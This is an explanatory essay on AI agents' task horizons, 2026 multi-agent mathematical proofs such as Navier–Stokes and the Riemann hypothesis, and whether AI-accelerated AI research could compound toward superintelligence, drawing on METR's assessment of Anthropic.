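Agents are a more realistic test of the compounding argument because they work on long tasks with tools and can see some of their mistakes. METR's 50% task length, measured in human working time, is called an agent's time horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Under this constant hazard, the agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the half-life.

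This is LeCun's formula with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. It implies that the horizon for 80% success is only about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% is about one sixty-ninth. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

Ord has since withdrawn the constant hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that used a more flexible curve,

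S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^κ)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. With κ = 1 the hazard is constant, and with κ below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Estimates put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Agent (κ = 0.6) | Person (κ = 0.37) |
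|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times the horizon | under 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

On these figures, agents succeed more often on very long tasks than the compounding argument predicts, and less often on short ones. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because they repair mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that the curves can't show this, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks, which looks like a falling hazard even though the hazard is constant within each kind of task. Running the same tasks repeatedly can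 separate the two explanations.

The time horizon has grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If an agent's failure rate were constant throughout a task, a rise from one hour to 16 would mean that this rate had fallen by a factor of 16. Errors limit the length of task that a given model can finish, but so far that limit has risen with each generation of models.

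How far it has moved since then is unclear. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

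## What have the largest reasoning runs achieved?

The largest reasoning runs have proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, including one version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof assistant Lean has accepted several of the proofs, but few people claim to understand them. It is much less clear why the runs succeeded, because they combined a stronger model, more computation, communication between agents and formal checking, and no published test separates their effects.

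### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth motion lasts forever when no outside force acts on the fluid, while C and D say that it can break down when such a force is allowed.

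On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, which say that smooth solutions can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and the force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations grow without bound, and the difficulty was making them cancel precisely enough for the force to stay smooth. The proof does not settle what happens without a force.

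On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier problems. The agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August and describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on statements A and B and others on C and D.

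One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in these equations with no outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that later found the proof.

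After the 88-hour search, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced 130 billion output tokens. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that speed would need about a century to produce all 130 billion tokens.

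OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

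### What people contributed, and who deserves credit

OpenAI's staff chose the problems, assigned the four statements to different groups, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and arranged for the groups to share ideas. They also started with a valuable clue, a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says that everyone already expected Navier–Stokes to be the next one solved.

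The rumour came from the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were collaborating in a personal capacity. With help from AI models, they had found a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes this result as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and whether their drafts in Codex had played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that the researcher called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

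OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It first said that it could not rule out an indirect effect, because data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

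The dispute affects how much the run reveals about the model's ability. Choosing to allow an outside force is a large part of the solution, and a hint to try it would save a lot of searching. OpenAI says it tried all four statements, which would make such a hint less important.

### The formal proof and the written paper differ

OpenAI published a 166-page paper together with the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean code did not follow the paper's argument. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorems are weaker because they need m + 5, and their proofs differ slightly from the lemma's. The paper and the Lean code also have different bounds on the fluid's pressure later in the proof, with different arguments for them.

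In one example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for this proof in Lean, the model returned a valid one based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the theorem, but it had not checked the argument that the user supplied.

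Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore depends on the Lean proof, and the paper still needs ordinary review. Mathematicians told NPR that the paper was very hard to learn from, so that review will be slow. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried".

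### Later claims and how far anyone has checked them

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve satisfiability problems. OpenAI released these two proofs so that experts could study them.

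The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A solution to the Millennium problem must prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first and asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. They published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully.

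Two claims followed on 20 November, and human mathematicians directed the work in both. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He admits he has not yet mastered all of the argument.

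On the same day, he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. If the paper is correct, it answers the question that OpenAI's proof left open.

Press reports conflict on how far others have checked these two proofs. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the formal statement and the proof. Hindustan Times wrote on 25 November that nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either formal statement matched the real problem, but this was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis.

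In their check, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. On 26 November, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* still described the Lean developers' verdict as the nearest thing to confirmation available for now.

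| Claim | Made by | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | OpenAI's agents | Lean has accepted the proof; Clay is reviewing the result |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | OpenAI's model | Proof released for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI's model | Proof released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI's model | Outside committee satisfied; written proof unpublished |
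| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | Lean and Mathlib communities certify statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI | A necessary data file is missing; no outside check |

None of this work has won a Clay prize yet. Clay's rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and to win general acceptance among mathematicians. Acceptance of the Riemann hypothesis proof will be unusual because nobody has read all of it. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

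### Success rates on open problems

Lists of solved problems leave out most of the failures. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in September and announced a solution to only one, although it moved agents off the others early. Tests with a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget give a better idea of how often models succeed.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark. Its problems are at research level, but the people who wrote them know the answers. The best model solved about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. Epoch later corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one, scoring 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

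Astra could answer nearly every hard question that its examiners had already solved, but it has solved few problems that nobody had. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems, and Astra solved two of them (3%). It reportedly reached five (7%) after more than $220,000 of computation.

These results are consistent with the proofs because the budgets were so different. If the $220,000 was spread evenly over the 68 problems, each received about $3,200. The Navier–Stokes run would have cost about 2,000 times that amount at Astra's public price, and it used a stronger model. But the low score is a reason not to treat a few famous successes as typical.

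### What caused the successes?

To find the cause, researchers would have to change one part of a run and keep the rest the same. The table lists the comparisons that would help most.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Stronger model | GPT-6 Astra with the same agents, tokens and prompts |
| More computation | The new model with 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens |
| Communication | The same agents and tokens, with messages turned off |
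| Formal checking | The same team with and without Lean during the search |
| Human guidance | The same team given only the statement of the problem |

One run of each method would not be enough to tell which is better. Suppose one method solves a certain kind of problem half the time and another solves it a fifth of the time. With a single run of each, both would succeed or both fail half the time, and the worse method would come out ahead one time in ten. Testing every cause on many problems would be very expensive at several million dollars a run, but smaller versions are affordable.

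According to OpenAI's account, the 17 hours of Lean work came after the agents had found their argument, so formal checking probably did more to confirm the proof than to find it. The size of the team probably doesn't fully explain the results either, because nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler result.

The stronger model is probably the most important cause. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the new model had performed much better than earlier ones on its benchmarks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a smaller comparison of one single-agent and four multi-agent designs, found that average scores on four benchmarks rose consistently with model strength. The Riemann proof also came from another company's model, steered by one mathematician.

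Even so, the effects of the model and the communication may be impossible to separate completely. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. The weights of such a model then include skill at working in a team. Turning off the messages would test the model under conditions its training had not prepared it for, so the test might understate what the model could do alone.

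### Do parallel agents add ability or only speed?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that the gains measured in experiments with about 100 agents are far lower than those assumed by forecasts of runaway self-improvement, and that the gap becomes enormous when he extrapolates both to a billion agents.

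That extension is the weakest part of his case, since a curve fitted to small teams may not hold for teams millions of times larger. Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing work could change the result.

Several experiments support him. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of agents did worse than their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. If an expert correctly estimates a quantity as 100 and everyone else says 60, averaging gives 80 in a team of two but 68 in a team of five.

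Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that adding agents helped up to a point, after which groups could split into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that clear human instructions improved results more than extra agents did, and that teams of different models beat teams of identical ones.

The best evidence against Naam comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), in which agents with no fixed roles shared files in a common directory while working on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A team of communicating agents solved as many tasks as about four times as many agents working alone. If a lone agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 25 independent agents succeeds is 22%. Letting those 25 communicate would raise the chance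 to 63%, the same as for 100 independent agents.

Park and colleagues found that the factor grew with the size of the team, and that a team could reliably solve a task that no agent could solve alone. Teamwork therefore extended what the agents could do, whereas a constant factor of four would have been a saving in computation, much as Naam expects. In another task, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to make a program for recognising handwritten digits as small as possible. Working together, they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate attempts and 2,461 for the best human solution.

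Communication helped only when the agents had enough computation and could tell whether they were making progress. Otherwise, independent agents sometimes did better. The gains also started from a low base, with teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching only 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. The two results are scored differently, but they suggest that a better model can add far more than dozens of extra copies of an older one.

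Anthropic has published a larger test of speed, in which agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had to formalise a known argument. In September, dozens of agents took 11 days with a specialised platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents used only general tools and a shared database. The Russian news site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that this attempt took 28.7 hours and used about a third as many tokens as the first.

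The second attempt was about nine times faster. It used more agents, but it also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier work. Anthropic also gave the agents 59 intermediate results to prove on the way to the theorem, so people had done some of the planning. Lean's checks let the agents build on one another's work without having to trust it.

The hardest intermediate result was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The lead agent eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split the work into a tree of 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished after 28.4 hours. The extra agents helped here because they could prove separate parts of the problem at the same time.

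The Navier–Stokes run also weakens Naam's distinction between speed and ability. If a lone agent would need a century to find a proof, that proof is out of reach in practice, and a team that finishes in 88 hours makes it obtainable. But nobody knows whether a single agent would ever have found the proof, or whether 1,000 agents would have needed much longer than 10,000.

Naam's argument is strongest for problems that need a new idea before anyone can divide up the work. The Yang–Mills proof was probably not one of these, because it extends a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a large group of agents solved the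 mass gap problem soon, without a much stronger model, that would be good evidence against Naam's argument.

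## Could extended reasoning lead to superintelligence?

Extended reasoning is unlikely to produce superintelligence by itself, but it could contribute if developers train models on its results or use it to speed up AI research, and they already do both. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Nobody yet knows whether this kind of progress can keep accelerating unless developers keep adding chips and staff.

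### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), described three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence would do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would combine many lesser minds and far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence would be at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

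Inference-time computation most directly enables the collective form of superintelligence, because anyone with enough chips can run more agents, as OpenAI did with 10,000 for the Navier–Stokes problem. How much the extra agents help depends on how well they can divide the work.

A longer chain of thought makes each answer slower, so greater speed has to come from hardware and better software. The Navier–Stokes agents already averaged about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 1,800 words a minute if a token is three-quarters of a word. That is about 12 times as fast as people talk. A model that worked at that rate and could do everything a person can would be a modest speed superintelligence.

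The quality of a model's thinking is harder to improve by giving it more time. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to think would not discover calculus. Language models aren't limited in quite the same way, since in theory a transformer can carry out any computation if it writes enough steps. But it has to find the right steps, and it is unclear from the pass@k results how far training extends what a model can find.

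Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. For example, a large, fast team of artificial researchers might design a system smarter than any of its members. Extended reasoning may therefore matter more for what it can contribute to training and research than for what it can do in a single answer.

### A limit that no longer holds

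Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, warn against assuming that language models' current weaknesses are permanent. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that people used to say these models think in a single pass and can't reason in long chains. Developers have since overcome that limit by having models write out their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether language models will reach superintelligence, and think another design might get there first.

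Their example is a good one, but the fix was unusually simple, since the model only had to write down its working. No one has found such a simple fix for poor research judgement or for the huge amount of data that models need. The example shows that a known limit can be overcome quickly, but gives little indication of which remaining limits will be.

### Turning slow answers into quick ones

Extended reasoning could also make models permanently better through a repeating cycle. A model reasons at length and reaches better answers than it could give immediately. Developers train it on those answers, so its quick answers improve. The improved model then starts the next round of extended reasoning. Researchers call the reasoning step amplification and the training step distillation.

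This cycle has worked very well in board games. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named it expert iteration in a 2017 paper on the game of Hex. That same year, DeepMind used a similar method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, and then for AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaGo Zero played itself millions of times and beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players.

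AlphaGo Zero's network immediately suggested moves for a position and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which gave better choices than the network's first suggestions. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual winners, and the next search used the improved network.

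Search made the program much stronger. DeepMind rated the finished program at 5,185 on the Elo scale when it searched and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version for questions that have no fixed rules. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the combined answers, and the person repeats the process with copies of that assistant. Christiano wanted to keep AI systems under human judgement as they became more capable. In 2018 he, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, tested the method on simple algorithmic tasks, with a program standing in for the person.

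The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models closely resembles these methods, except that the model makes many attempts at each problem instead of using search.

### What takes the place of the rules?

In Go, a program can use the rules to work out exactly what each move leads to and who has won. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves along with the program. Other fields need substitutes for both the rules and the opponent.

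| Field or method | How the slow answer improves | What decides whether it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Search through possible moves | The rules of the game |
| Formal mathematics | Many attempts at a proof | A proof checker |
| Programming | Attempts revised after errors | Tests, which can miss faults |
| Christiano's proposal | A person and copies of the model divide the question | The person's judgement |
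| Research plans | Long reasoning and review | Experts, or results months later |

Without a reliable check, the cycle can stall or reinforce mistakes. It stalled within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers. A proof checker avoids both failures, but someone still has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

Naam therefore expects narrow superintelligence in fields where machines can produce unlimited training examples and check them almost perfectly without waiting for people or the physical world. He thinks this has already happened in games and is now happening in formal mathematics. But a system that surpasses humans at mathematics may not have better judgement than they do about anything else.

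The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that models can get plenty of practice with checkable results in AI research itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research, like much recent AI mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, since it would work ten times as fast and never stop. Compared with a person working 40 hours a week, the exact figure would be 42 (10 × 168 ÷ 40).

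A program can check the results of some parts of AI research, such as whether a change makes training faster or lowers a model's error. It is much harder to check whether a research question was worth asking or whether an experiment settled it.

### Gains that shrink or grow

Whether repeated improvement runs away depends on how much each round contributes to the next. Suppose the first round raises a model's ability by 10 points on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round brings r times the gain of the one before. If r is below 1, the total approaches

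total gain = 10 / (1 − r)

| r | Gains in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 | No limit |

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself. r is a simple measure of that return.

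An essay on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argues that machine design could have diminishing returns like those in chess. If a machine's rate of improvement grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow over time T like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The essay presents this as a plausible possibility rather than a measurement, but it shows that an intelligence explosion is not automatic.

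The length of each round also matters. With r at 1.2 and rounds of six months, the model gains 260 points in five years, which is rapid but finite. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. The total gain is then unlimited if r is 1 or more, but it still stops at 20 points if r is 0.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each round rapidly approaches zero.

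In practice, each round of model improvement includes training runs, experiments and safety tests, all of which take time. Companies or governments can also require a minimum wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would allow no more than six rounds a year. The newsletter objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows its own rule.

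### A more realistic version of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number r with separate links that researchers could measure. It defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one measure, the computation needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

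Progress sustains its own acceleration in their basic model if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here C is the ability of AI models, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The term on the left is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find. The product is the effect of AI helping with its own research, as better algorithms make better models, which find algorithms faster.

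For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If a 1% rise in A raises C by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in C speeds up research by 0.8%, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. Progress would gradually slow without more people or chips. If the effect of C on research rose from 0.8 to 1.3, the sum would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate by itself. A fixed r below 1 imposes a ceiling, but a sum below 1 does not, because discoveries continue at a falling percentage rate.

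The feedback loop of AI improving AI can weaken as it speeds up. If models can write code but not choose good experiments, human researchers become the bottleneck. If every idea needs a large-scale test, the supply of chips limits progress. Even fully automating AI research would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Models could also improve their scores on AI research tasks without becoming much more useful for other work.

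### Can reasoning models do AI research?

AI companies already use models for much of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Naam notes that the company's graph shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none without human help.

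The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-specified tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI's own data show that the system still needs a lot of help. According to Naam, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They could handle tasks of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The results for July were no better than the average since January.

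Naam estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that real research is much harder than the software tasks in benchmarks, or that research tasks are less clearly specified.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research judgement more directly. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

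The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

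Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents never recommended accepting their own work, and their self-reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the study. This resembles the failure to use good feedback on mathematics problems, except that fixing this study would have required starting again.

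Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same faults. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Newer models might also do better. The study is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could fail badly at open-ended research while handling its engineering well, but it can't show how often they fail.

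### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Models could speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how much models speed up research. The staff interviewed researchers and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark performance had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's overall estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures,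 Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these informal polls little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

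The estimate itself is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was a third higher, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on a small news site, reports that METR also gets an acceleration of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

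Outsiders can't check much of the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

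The finding changes how Anthropic's earlier assurances look. The company's warning threshold is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

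### Would a doubled pace keep rising?

A doubling of the pace does not by itself show that r is 1 or more. Suppose that more chips and staff add 10 points in every round, and that AI's help adds r times the previous round's gain.

| Round | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 24.4 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 40 | 53.7 |
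| Eventually | 20 | 50 | No limit | No limit |

With r at 0.5, the pace of progress almost doubles and then levels off, while with r at 1 it doubles by the second round and keeps increasing. METR's result could fit either case, and distinguishing them would take further rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a fuller model: rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

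Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's figures imply a much larger effect on researchers. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that it takes ten times as much, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

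She warns that if these gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, they might not compound. To go from twice the old pace to four times, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they originally did. That would take 49 times the original labour, even if new ideas got no harder to find, so AI's help would have to grow about fivefold.

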